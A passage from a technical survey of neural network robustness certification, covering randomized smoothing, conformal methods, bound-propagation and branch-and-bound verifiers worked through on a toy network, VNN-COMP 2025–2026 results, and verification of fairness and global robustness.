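Ordinary networks cope badly with noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noise, while many newer systems first remove the noise with a diffusion model, a type of network best known for generating images. The denoised images still contain errors, so Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, train the classifier on the noise that misleads it most. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use a second smoothed network to choose σ for each image. The table compares results on ImageNet:

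| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 57–67% | 49% | 37% | Not given | 19% |
| Denoising, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Denoising, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| σ chosen for each image (Sun and colleagues) | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |
| Denoising, training on the hardest noise (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 68–79% | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |

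The two rows with a fixed σ show the main trade-off. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. The 0% at radius 2.0 comes from a limit of the method. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies agree, the bound p is only 0.9993, so the largest possible radius is 3.2σ, or 1.6 when σ = 0.5.

Choosing σ for each image gives one system that works at every radius in the table, but a fixed σ works better when the required radius is known in advance. The figures in the first and last rows come from more than one value of σ, so no single classifier achieves all of them. Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest results but tested only 100 images, so their margin of error at radius 1.0 is about nine percentage points.

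Certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports about 3 minutes for plain smoothing and 26 minutes with a diffusion model. According to *RRISE* (2026), some methods reduce the average computation by using fewer noisy copies for easy inputs, but they must still run the network on those copies.

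A certificate based on a Lipschitz constant can be a better use of computing time than smoothing. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compares the two on the same network, where smoothing needed more than 1,000 samples to give the better result.

### The limit for ℓ∞ perturbations

Changing each of an input's d values by ε moves the input an ℓ2 distance of ε√d. A certified ℓ2 radius r therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes this kind of conversion as the state of the art for certified ℓ∞ robustness.

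An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers an ℓ∞ change of less than one level out of 255. Covering the common benchmark of 4/255 would need an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 values per image, 8/255 needs a radius of 1.74. Sun and colleagues certify 8.8% of the test images at a radius of 1.75. For the leading network on RobustBench, the upper limit on robust accuracy at 8/255 is 73.71%.

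With normal noise, a tighter proof alone cannot remove this limit. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any perturbation beyond the certified ℓ2 radius, some base classifier with the same class probabilities under noise would give a smoothed classifier that changes its answer. An ℓ∞ ball too large to fit inside the certified ℓ2 ball contains such perturbations, so certifying it requires more information about the network than those probabilities. Cohen and colleagues also point out that high-resolution images remain recognisable under stronger noise. This allows a larger σ, which can offset the growth of √d as the resolution rises.

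### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction derives a guarantee from the ranks of past results. Suppose a tester generates 999 random perturbations of (0.5, 0.5) within a radius of 0.13 and sorts the example network's outputs from lowest to highest. The output for another perturbation from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no higher than the 950th output. The 950th output will usually be about 1.235, which is below 1.25, so the class has at least a 95% chance of staying the same.

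This argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the old and new data is equally likely. Independent samples from one distribution are exchangeable. The network can be of any kind, and *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025) notes that the guarantee holds even if the model is wrong about the data. In the example, the tester controls the distribution of perturbations, so exchangeability holds for further test perturbations. It may not hold for the errors of a real sensor, and it does not hold for perturbations chosen by an attacker.

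Verification tools have begun to use the approach. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a report on a yearly contest for verifiers, lists the tool NNV, which combines conventional proofs with a conformal method. The conformal method scales better to large networks and inputs, but its guarantees are only probabilistic.

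Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use conformal methods to reduce the computation that smoothing requires. They replace the computationally heavy certificate with a quick test and use a set of ordinary, unlabelled images to decide how strict the test must be. In an ImageNet experiment with an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, the quick test approved 56% of the images using 51 runs of the network per image, while full smoothing certified 70% using 2,000. Running full smoothing only on the images that the quick test rejected brought the total approved to 72%, with an average of 829 runs per image.

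The guarantee is weaker than that of smoothing. On average, the quick test approves a changed prediction for at most 5% of future inputs, but these errors could be concentrated in one class or one group of people. The guarantee allows for an attacker, because only the original images, not the perturbed versions, have to be exchangeable with the calibration images. A new camera or a different mix of scenes could break this exchangeability. *Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model* (2026) discusses conformal methods that tolerate such departures in return for a weaker guarantee.

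### Average case or worst case

Webb and colleagues give two main reasons to measure how often a network fails. First, many useful networks have at least one counterexample, and labeling them "not robust" doesn't distinguish a network that fails once in a hundred cases from one that fails once in a billion. Second, most applications accept some risk, so showing that failures are sufficiently rare can be enough. Deterministic proofs are often infeasible for large networks, while sampling only requires running the network.

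They also acknowledge that their measure may be unsuitable if there is an effective attacker. For example, the linear score from the beginning has 784 weights of 0.1 or −0.1. If the class changes when the score falls by 1, and each input can move by up to 0.05, uniform random noise has a chance below one in 10³⁰ of changing the class. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can change it by moving each input by only 0.013.

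Optimising for one measure can also worsen the other. Zhang and colleagues train with less weight on the most extreme perturbations, because concentrating on the worst case can leave more of the common failures uncorrected.

An average failure rate can also hide how failures are distributed across inputs and over time. A network that fails on 1% of perturbations of every input has the same average as one that always fails on 1% of inputs and never on the rest. For loan decisions, the second network may be worse, because the same applicants would be affected every time. In a camera that takes ten images per second, a failure rate of 1.9% means an isolated error about every five seconds if the noise changes with every image, and later images may correct it. If the failures come from a constant calibration error instead, 1.9% of cameras could be wrong all the time.

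*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out that certified accuracy is the probability that a random input has a certificate. A test set can only estimate this probability, so statistics are still needed even when every certificate is a mathematical proof.

Average-case measures suit sensor noise, vibration and other chance disturbances with a measured distribution. They are also useful for comparing networks that all have counterexamples. Worst-case measures are needed for spam filters, malware detectors and other systems that people try to fool. They are also safer when the distribution is unknown or a single failure would be intolerable. Some systems need both. For example, a camera that reads road signs needs a failure rate for rain and other weather, and a worst-case test for deliberate changes to the signs.

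## Proving robustness around one input

Since testing cannot cover every input in a ball, a verifier has to calculate with the whole ball at once. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools, several of which work in a similar order. They search briefly for a counterexample, then calculate quick, loose bounds on the output. If these bounds are inconclusive, the tools tighten them or divide the problem into smaller cases.

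### The worst margin

The margin of an input is the amount by which the output meets the requirement. In the example network, class A requires an output of at most 1.25, so the margin is 1.25 − N(x). The requirement holds for the whole perturbation set S(x₀) if the smallest margin is not negative:

min over x in S(x₀) of (1.25 − N(x)) ≥ 0

For a classifier with one score per class, the margin against a rival class is the expected class's score minus the rival's. With ten classes there are nine rivals, so the verifier has nine margins to check.

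An attack gives an upper bound on the smallest margin, because every input it tries has a margin at least that large. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, describes existing verifiers as programs that compute a lower bound on the quantity of interest, which here is the smallest margin. If that lower bound is at least 0, the requirement is true.

With a reference input of (0.5, 0.5) and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, both inputs range from 0.4 to 0.6. An attack quickly reaches (0.6, 0.6), where the output is 1.2 and the margin is 0.05. The verifier has to show that no other point in the square gives an output above 1.25. This is easy to show from the formula x1 + max(x1, x2), but a verifier starts from the weights and does not have the formula.

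### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation stores the lowest and highest possible value of every neuron and passes these ranges through the network. For the upper bound of a weighted sum, it takes the highest value of each input with a positive weight and the lowest value of each input with a negative weight. For the lower bound it does the opposite. ReLU replaces any negative end of a range with 0.

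In the example, x1 + x2 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and x1 − x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.2. After ReLU, the ranges are 0.8 to 1.2 and 0 to 0.2. Adding them gives an output between 0.8 and 1.4. Since 1.4 is above 1.25, the intervals do not prove the requirement.

The output can never reach 1.4, because the first neuron is largest when x2 = 0.6 and the second when x2 = 0.4, and x2 cannot have both values at once. Interval analysis bounds each neuron separately, although they share the same inputs. For a radius ε, the interval bound is 1 + 4ε, which stays within the limit up to ε = 0.0625, half the true maximum radius of 0.125.

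The method is still useful because it takes about as much computation as running the network twice. It also identifies the stable ReLU neurons, whose inputs keep the same sign throughout the perturbation set. The first neuron is stable here, so it acts as a plain sum and needs no approximation. All the difficulty comes from the second neuron, which is unstable.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of shared inputs. It describes each value as a centre plus multiples of common variables e1, e2 and so on, each between −1 and 1. The two inputs become

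x1 = 0.5 + 0.1·e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.1·e2

Sums and differences of such expressions are exact, so x1 + x2 = 1 + 0.1·e1 + 0.1·e2 and x1 − x2 = 0.1·e1 − 0.1·e2. The verifier finds the highest value of an expression by adding the absolute values of its coefficients to the centre.

An unstable ReLU has a bend, which a single linear expression cannot follow. The standard method encloses the bend between two parallel lines. If the neuron's input z ranges from l to u, both lines have the slope u / (u − l). With l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, the slope is 0.5 and the lines are 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.1. The verifier takes the middle line and adds a new variable for the error:

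ReLU(z) = 0.5z + 0.05 + 0.05·e3

Adding the two neurons gives

output = 1.05 + 0.15·e1 + 0.05·e2 + 0.05·e3

The upper bound is 1.05 + 0.25 = 1.3, which is better than 1.4 but still above the limit. For a radius ε, the bound is 1 + 3ε, so zonotopes prove the requirement up to a radius of about 0.083.

Athavale and colleagues (2026) analyze the same network over the whole domain from 0 to 1, but use a looser error term than the standard one. Their output bound is 3, whereas the method above gives 2.5 and the true maximum is 2. Their figures are valid bounds but should not be mixed with the ones given here.

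### Linear bound propagation

CROWN, the method behind several leading verifiers, bounds each unstable ReLU with a line above and a line below. It chooses their slopes separately, so the lines don't have to be parallel. It works backward from the output, layer by layer, replacing each unstable ReLU with whichever line gives a valid bound, until the bound depends only on the inputs. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line if the neuron's weight is positive and the lower line if it is negative.

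In the example, the upper line is 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.1. Substituting it gives

output ≤ (x1 + x2) + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.1

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 1.3 at (0.6, 0.6). CROWN therefore gives the same upper bound as the zonotope for this network, though the two can differ elsewhere. The network's real output at (0.6, 0.6) is 1.2, so this point would be a spurious counterexample.

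The lower line may have any slope from 0 to 1 as long as it passes through the origin. For a lower bound on ReLU(x1 − x2), a slope of 0.5 gives −0.1, while a slope of 0 gives the exact minimum, 0. The α-CROWN refinement adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound. It does not improve the upper bound of 1.3, because that calculation uses only the upper line, which is fixed.

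These calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. Ladner and colleagues note that the best tools of 2026, like those of 2025, combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound.

### Exact encodings

If the bounds remain too loose, a verifier can describe each ReLU exactly and hand the problem to a general-purpose solver. One option is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let y stand for ReLU(z), and let a be a new variable that can only be 0 or 1. The conditions are

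y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth conditions force y to equal z. If a = 0, the first and third force y to be 0. The solver finds that the maximum of x1 + x2 + y under these conditions is exactly 1.2.

Solvers usually begin by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier. In the example, the maximum is then 1.3 (at a = 0.5), the same as CROWN's bound. The solver reaches 1.2 only after it tries a = 0 and a = 1 separately. The starting bound also depends on l and u. If the range used for x1 − x2 were −1 to 1, the starting bound would be 1.7. This is one reason why α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competition in both 2025 and 2026, calculates tight ranges with α-CROWN before it uses a mixed-integer program. It uses mixed-integer programs only for smaller networks.

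The other option is satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logical choices with arithmetic. An SMT solver searches for values that meet all the conditions of a counterexample. In this example, both inputs must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the output must exceed 1.25, and either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z < 0 and y = 0. If z ≥ 0, the output is 2·x1, so x1 would have to exceed 0.625, which is above its limit of 0.6. If z < 0, the output is x1 + x2, which cannot exceed 1.2. Neither case can meet all the conditions, so no counterexample exists.

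In a large network, a contradiction often involves only a few neurons. NeuralSAT, developed at George Mason University, adds a rule to exclude each contradictory combination of neuron states. For example, if neurons 3 and 17 cannot both be active, it never tries that combination again, regardless of the other neurons' states. This technique, called conflict-driven clause learning, comes from solvers for logical formulas.

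### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits the problem into cases and quickly computes a bound for each. It discards every case whose bound proves the requirement and splits the remaining cases further.

The natural split in the example is the sign of x1 − x2, because the unstable neuron becomes stable in both cases:

1. If x1 ≥ x2, the neuron returns x1 − x2. The output is 2·x1, which is at most 1.2.
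2. If x1 ≤ x2, the neuron returns 0. The output is x1 + x2, which is also at most 1.2.

Both bounds are below 1.25, so the requirement is proved. For a radius ε, the bound is 1 + 2ε, which is also the true maximum. The table compares the methods:

| Method | Upper bound at ε = 0.1 | Bound for any ε | Largest radius proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.4 | 1 + 4ε | 0.0625 |
| Zonotope or CROWN | 1.3 | 1 + 3ε | About 0.083 |
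| Split on the sign of x1 − x2 | 1.2 | 1 + 2ε | 0.125 |

At a radius of 0.13, the bound in both cases is 1.26, which is too high. The input (0.63, 0.63) reaches this value, so the search ends with a real counterexample.

The β in α,β-CROWN refers to including the condition that defines each case, such as x1 ≥ x2, in the bound calculation. The example does not need this, because 2·x1 is at most 1.2 throughout the square. In deeper networks, ignoring these conditions can leave the bounds too loose.

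A verifier can also split the input region. Cutting the square into four horizontal strips, each 0.05 high, lowers the interval bound to exactly 1.25 in every strip, which is just enough without a zonotope or neuron split. With thousands of pixels, there are too many directions in which to cut. Agate, an early-stage tool in the 2026 competition, used only intervals and input splitting for its proofs. It proved 85 of the 139 requirements that the best tools proved on networks with five inputs, but none of 25 on image classifiers with 784 or 3,072 inputs. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, therefore splits inputs for small networks and neurons for larger ones.

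Splitting neurons can also take a lot of computation. With 30 unstable neurons there are up to 2³⁰ cases, or more than a billion, and the general problem is NP-complete. In practice, verifiers discard most cases early, especially if they split on neurons that strongly affect the bound. Some compare the bounds from several splits before choosing which split to use.

Clip-and-Verify also saves work, by removing the parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample. In the example, the CROWN bound implies that a counterexample must satisfy 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.1 > 1.25. Since neither input exceeds 0.6, x1 must be above 0.567 and x2 above 0.5. In this smaller rectangle, x1 − x2 lies between −0.033 and 0.1, so the upper line fits the ReLU more closely. The new bound is 1.225, which is below 1.25 and therefore proves the requirement without any split. According to Kaulen and colleagues, Clip-and-Verify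 more than halved both the size of the problem and the running time when α,β-CROWN checked the stability of neural controllers.

### The results from Lisbon

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition that compares verifiers on a shared set of problems, using rented computers of equal cost. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit. Teams set their own tools' parameters, so the ranking partly reflects how well each team tuned its tool.

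The 2026 competition, whose results the organisers presented in Lisbon in July, had 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. The extended benchmarks are those that fewer than half of the participants voted to include in the regular track. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one costs 150, and no answer scores 0. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points gets a score of 100 and the others a proportional score. These were the leading tools in the regular track:

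| Tool | Total score | Proved | Violated | Wrong or missing counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances, or 94%. Vibecheck was new. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it came close to the winner without a recorded error.

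The penalty for wrong answers can change the ranking. NeuralSAT solved 89% of the instances in safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, but scored 0 there because the organisers penalised 86 other answers. Without those penalties it would have scored about 89 there and narrowly overtaken PyRAT overall. In 2025 NeuralSAT had come second with 1,430.2 points, behind α,β-CROWN with 1,566.9 and ahead of PyRAT with 1,228.4. That year's competition used the same scoring system, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks.

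The number of parameters (weights and biases) in a network is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on seven of the 2026 benchmarks. "Undecided" includes timeouts and any other failure to answer.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
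| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CORA image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | About 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network in the table has no undecided instances, while one of the smallest types has the highest share, at 38.5%. This is partly because the requirements differ. Some of the VGGNet16 instances allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most neurons stable. Vision transformers also contain operations such as multiplication and softmax, which are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU.

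The Relusplitter benchmark isolates the effect of unstable neurons by rewriting a network to have more of them while still computing the same function. In the example network, one could replace x1 + x2 with the equivalent expression 1 + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). This increases the number of unstable neurons from one to three and raises the zonotope bound at ε = 0.1 from 1.3 to 1.4.

SuperSimple, a baseline without branch and bound, shows how much that technique contributes. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if the bounds are still too loose. It found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. The gap in proofs comes partly from how the benchmarks were designed. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the designers had removed images that basic CROWN could prove robust, and SuperSimple proved none of the rest.

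### Reading the four answers

In the competition, "sat" (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists, and "unsat" means that none does. These terms can look reversed because the queries describe a counterexample.

| Answer | Term in the query | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | unsat | The requirement holds for every input in the set, if the verifier is sound |
| Violated | sat | The requirement fails for the input that the verifier returns |
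| Unknown | unknown | Nothing, because the method stopped without deciding |
| Timeout | timeout | Nothing, though more time might give an answer |

When a verifier returns "unknown", the requirement may be true or false. For the example network, a verifier using only intervals would return "unknown" both at a radius of 0.1, where the requirement is true, and at 0.13, where it is false.

Anyone can check a violation by running the network on the counterexample, except in borderline cases where rounding matters. A proof is much harder to check, so mistakes can go unnoticed. The 2025 competition included SoundnessBench, a benchmark of 50 instances in which every requirement was false by design but the counterexamples were difficult to find. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, reported 18 instances as proved and NeuralSAT reported 12, and the main scoring gave points for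 all 30 claims. An alternative scoring, which allowed a tiny numerical tolerance in counterexamples, raised the two tools' error counts by 18 and 12.

The organisers can penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or the answer is known in advance. In 2026, ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, while the next best tool reported 123. This could be a real advance, but Kaulen and colleagues explain that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers because its designers had removed nearly all instances with counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

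Some developers never intended their tool's "proved" result to mean a proof. SobolBox estimates the range of outputs from samples and an optimiser, which can miss extreme values. Its developer describes its "unsat" (proved) results as "high-confidence but unsound".

### Why solved cases alone mislead

The best data on timeouts come from six image classifiers that researchers trained to be easy to certify. They ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out, using about 35 days of computing without producing an answer. The last column below adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, because the network might still be robust on those images.

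| Data set and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
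| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy is almost six points below the standard network's, but their ranges overlap, so the wide network could be the more robust of the two. If a report left out timeouts and counted only decided images, the figures would be 70.4% for the wide network and 70.7% for the standard one. The networks would look equally good, even though the verifier failed to decide more than twice as many images for the wide one. Leaving out timeouts usually favours the network that is harder to verify, because undecided images are dropped from the total instead of counting as unproved.

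The choice of instances matters just as much. The competition used 60 images for these six networks and deliberately included many hard ones. In the earlier runs, α,β-CROWN had decided 24 of them within 100 seconds and another 18 within 1,000 seconds, and had timed out on the other 18. It solved 63% of this selection, compared with 95% of the unselected images.

A single ranking also hides differences between tools. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* (NNV stands for neural network verification) measures how many instances each verifier adds to those the others solve. The leading verifiers complemented one another, and none was consistently better than the rest. In the 2022 competition, for example, nnenum solved many instances that PeregriNN did not, and vice versa. Running a second verifier on the undecided instances can therefore solve more of them than giving the first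 one more time.

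## Proving properties of every pair of inputs

Global robustness, monotonicity and individual fairness all compare two runs of a network, but most verifiers analyse one run at a time. Self-composition lets these verifiers check two-run properties, using the reduction that Clarkson and Schneider proved for k-safety properties. It treats two copies of the network as one larger network, called the product network, which takes a pair of inputs (x, x′) and returns the pair of outputs (N(x), N(x′)).

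The reduction is exact, but the bounds that a verifier calculates on the product network can be very loose. In the example network, let both inputs range from 0 to 1, and let x′ differ from x by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. The two outputs then differ by at most 0.2. Interval bounds give 0 to 2 for the first neuron and 0 to 1 for the second, which puts the bounds on each copy's output at 0 and 3. Subtracting one range from the other ignores the fact that x and x′ are close, and shows only that the outputs differ by at most 3. The network's real outputs range from 0 to 2, so even inputs at opposite corners of the domain have outputs that differ by at most 2.

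### Following the difference through the layers

A verifier can instead track a third quantity for each neuron, the difference between its values in the two runs. Each input differs by at most 0.1, so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each differ by at most 0.2. Any biases would cancel, since both copies add the same constant. ReLU has a slope of 0 or 1, so it never enlarges a difference, and each neuron's output also differs by at most 0.2. The sum of the two neurons therefore differs by at most 0.4.

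This limit is still twice the true value, because the first neuron changes by 0.2 only if both inputs move in the same direction, and the second only if they move in opposite directions. But the limit now shrinks with the radius. For ε = 0.01 it is ±0.04, while separate intervals still give ±3.

### Confidence in the product network

In 2024 Athavale and colleagues combined self-composition with Marabou, a verifier that searches for values satisfying a set of linear and piecewise-linear conditions. Marabou has no operation that returns a network's class, so they ran one query for each class. In the query for class i, Marabou searches for two close inputs where the network assigns class i to the first with confidence above the threshold τ and gives some other class a higher score than i on the second. If no query has a solution, the asymmetric condition holds.

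The difficulty is the confidence, because softmax uses exponentials and Marabou accepts only straight pieces. The method therefore approximates softmax in two steps. The first looks only at the lead, the gap between the highest score and the second highest. With n classes,

Sig(lead − ln(n − 1)) ≤ confidence ≤ Sig(lead), where Sig(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The confidence is close to the upper limit if all rivals except the strongest have negligible scores, and equals the lower limit if all n − 1 rivals tie. (The paper's formula has a plus sign before ln(n − 1), but its proof works only with a minus sign. Three equal scores give a confidence of 1/3, but the plus sign would make the lower limit 2/3.) The second step replaces the curve Sig with 35 straight segments that differ from it by at most δ, a chosen error set here to 0.005.

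The total error in the confidence is at most

(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ

| Classes | Largest error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2δ |
| 3 | 0.17 + 2δ |
| 5 | 0.33 + 2δ |
| 10 | 0.5 + 2δ |
| 1,000 | 0.94 + 2δ |

The ten-class figure comes from a lead of ln 3, or about 1.1. At that lead, the real confidence can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, depending on the scores of the eight lowest-scoring classes, which the approximation leaves out.

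To certify a threshold τ, the user has to run the query at τ minus the approximation error. The soundness proof also requires the approximate confidence to exceed 0.5, so with five classes the method can certify only thresholds above about 0.84. With ten classes, τ would have to exceed 1, the maximum confidence, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a digit classifier. Athavale and colleagues therefore restrict the method to networks with two to five classes.

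### What the 2024 method proved

The fairness tests used two networks, one for German credit data and one for COMPAS data on reoffending. The tests checked whether two people who differ in a sensitive attribute can receive different classes when the network classifies one of them with high confidence.

| Network | Attribute | Threshold | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Gender | 0.5 | Proved | 10 s |
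| German credit | Age | 0.5 | Proved | 11 s |
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.5 | Counterexample | 7 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.5 | Counterexample | 18 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.99 | Counterexample | 26 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.999 | Proved | 171 min |

For the fifth result, the confidence that Marabou works with can be off by about 0.17 because COMPAS has three classes. The real network's confidence on this counterexample is the 96.9% mentioned earlier. The network is therefore unfair at thresholds below 0.969 and fair above 0.999, but it is not known whether it is fair in between. The proof took about 400 times as long as the search that found this counterexample, and it covers only decisions in which the top score leads by at least 6.9.

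For global robustness, Athavale and colleagues found counterexamples for the German credit network at thresholds below 0.7 and proofs above 0.75. Their automated binary search for the lowest provable threshold took 45 seconds. For networks trained on COMPAS, law-school records and the Adult census data, they proved robustness at thresholds above 0.5, in at most 50 seconds per query.

Some of these proofs may mean little. The Adult network has two classes (income above or below $50,000), so every input off the class boundary has a confidence above 0.5. A proof with a confidence threshold just above 0.5 therefore comes close to proving the plain definition of global robustness, which only a constant classifier can satisfy on a connected domain. The network's accuracy is 77%, and roughly three-quarters of the people in the Adult data earn less than $50,000, so the network may give nearly everyone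 the same answer.

Other fairness verifiers reduce the problem by dividing the input space. Khedr and Shoukry's CertiFair compares only people in the same categories, as described earlier. FairQuant reports the share of parts it has proved fair. Athavale and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that this share does not guarantee fairness across the entire input space. It could still be more useful than a timeout, since a regulator can see how much of the space remains unproved.

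### Encoding two nearby inputs

The 2026 paper replaces Marabou with a tool called TwoSafe, which uses zonotopes, again with variables between −1 and 1. TwoSafe keeps one zonotope for each run and a third for the difference between them. It builds on VeryDiff, which compares two versions of a network on the same input, so the difference there starts at 0. For global robustness the inputs themselves differ, and Athavale and colleagues show that several natural ways of describing them fail. Take one input between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.1:

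- With a shared variable, both inputs are 0.5 + 0.5e, and a separate variable describes their difference. The formulas then make the two inputs equal, so the analysis can miss pairs such as 0 and 0.1. A "proof" could be false.
- With independent variables, the inputs are 0.5 + 0.5e1 and 0.5 + 0.5e2. Every close pair is included, but so are 0 and 1. The difference can be as large as 1 instead of 0.1, which makes the bounds far too loose.
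- With a one-sided shift, x is 0.5 + 0.5e and x′ is x + 0.1s. The inputs stay close, but x′ can reach −0.1 or 1.1, so the verifier may report a counterexample outside the domain. Shrinking the range of x to keep x′ inside would leave x values below 0.1 and above 0.9 unchecked.

The solution, a differential halo zonotope, divides the perturbation between the two runs:

x = 0.5 + 0.45e + 0.05a and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45e + 0.05b

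The variable e moves both inputs together, while a and b move each of them separately by up to 0.05. Each input covers exactly the range from 0 to 1, and their difference, 0.05a − 0.05b, exactly the range from −0.1 to 0.1. For example, the pair 0 and 0.1 corresponds to e = −1, a = −1 and b = 1. The researchers used Isabelle, a proof checker, to confirm that the encoding contains every allowed pair and no others. If the network takes several numbers as input, each number has its own e, a and b.

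The encoding alone does not make the bounds tight. If a verifier passes both halo zonotopes through the example network and subtracts them only at the end, it bounds the difference by ±0.7. Most of that, ±0.5, comes from the error variables that the two copies add at the unstable neuron. These variables are independent, so they do not cancel even if the two inputs are equal. The third zonotope avoids this by carrying the difference through each ReLU directly, so it gives a difference of exactly 0 for equal inputs.

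### Checking classes and splitting cases

TwoSafe uses a linear condition on the scores instead of approximating softmax inside the network. A confidence above τ requires the class's score to lead every other score by at least ln(τ / (1 − τ)), which is about 2.2 for τ = 0.9. For each pair of different classes j and k, TwoSafe uses a linear-programming solver to check whether class j can have this lead in the first run while class k has it in the second, within the tracked limit on the difference between the runs. For the asymmetric condition, class k only needs the highest score in the second run. If the solver finds no solution for any pair, the condition holds.

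However, a large enough lead does not guarantee the required confidence. With ten classes, an input with a lead of 2.2 can have a confidence of only 0.5. A proof therefore covers some inputs that the condition would exempt, and the solver can find pairs that are not real counterexamples. TwoSafe checks each pair by running the network on it.

If the result is inconclusive, TwoSafe splits the problem by cutting the range of a variable. Halving the range of e, for example, produces one case in which both inputs lie between 0 and 0.55 and another in which both lie between 0.45 and 1. These ranges overlap by ε, so at least one case contains both inputs of every close pair. Cutting the input range itself at 0.5 and giving both runs the same half would miss pairs such as 0.48 and 0.52.

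### Networks that TwoSafe can handle

Athavale and colleagues tested 20 combinations of network, radius and threshold for each condition, with a limit of two hours per query. TwoSafe proved 12 of the 20 asymmetric queries and 15 of the 20 symmetric ones, and found a counterexample to one more. It ran out of time or memory on the rest.

| Network | Inputs | ReLU neurons | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
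| Law school | 4 | 7 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Particle classifier for CERN | 16 | 80 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 in six layers of 50 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Human activity from sensors | 561 | 500 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10, and 1 violated |

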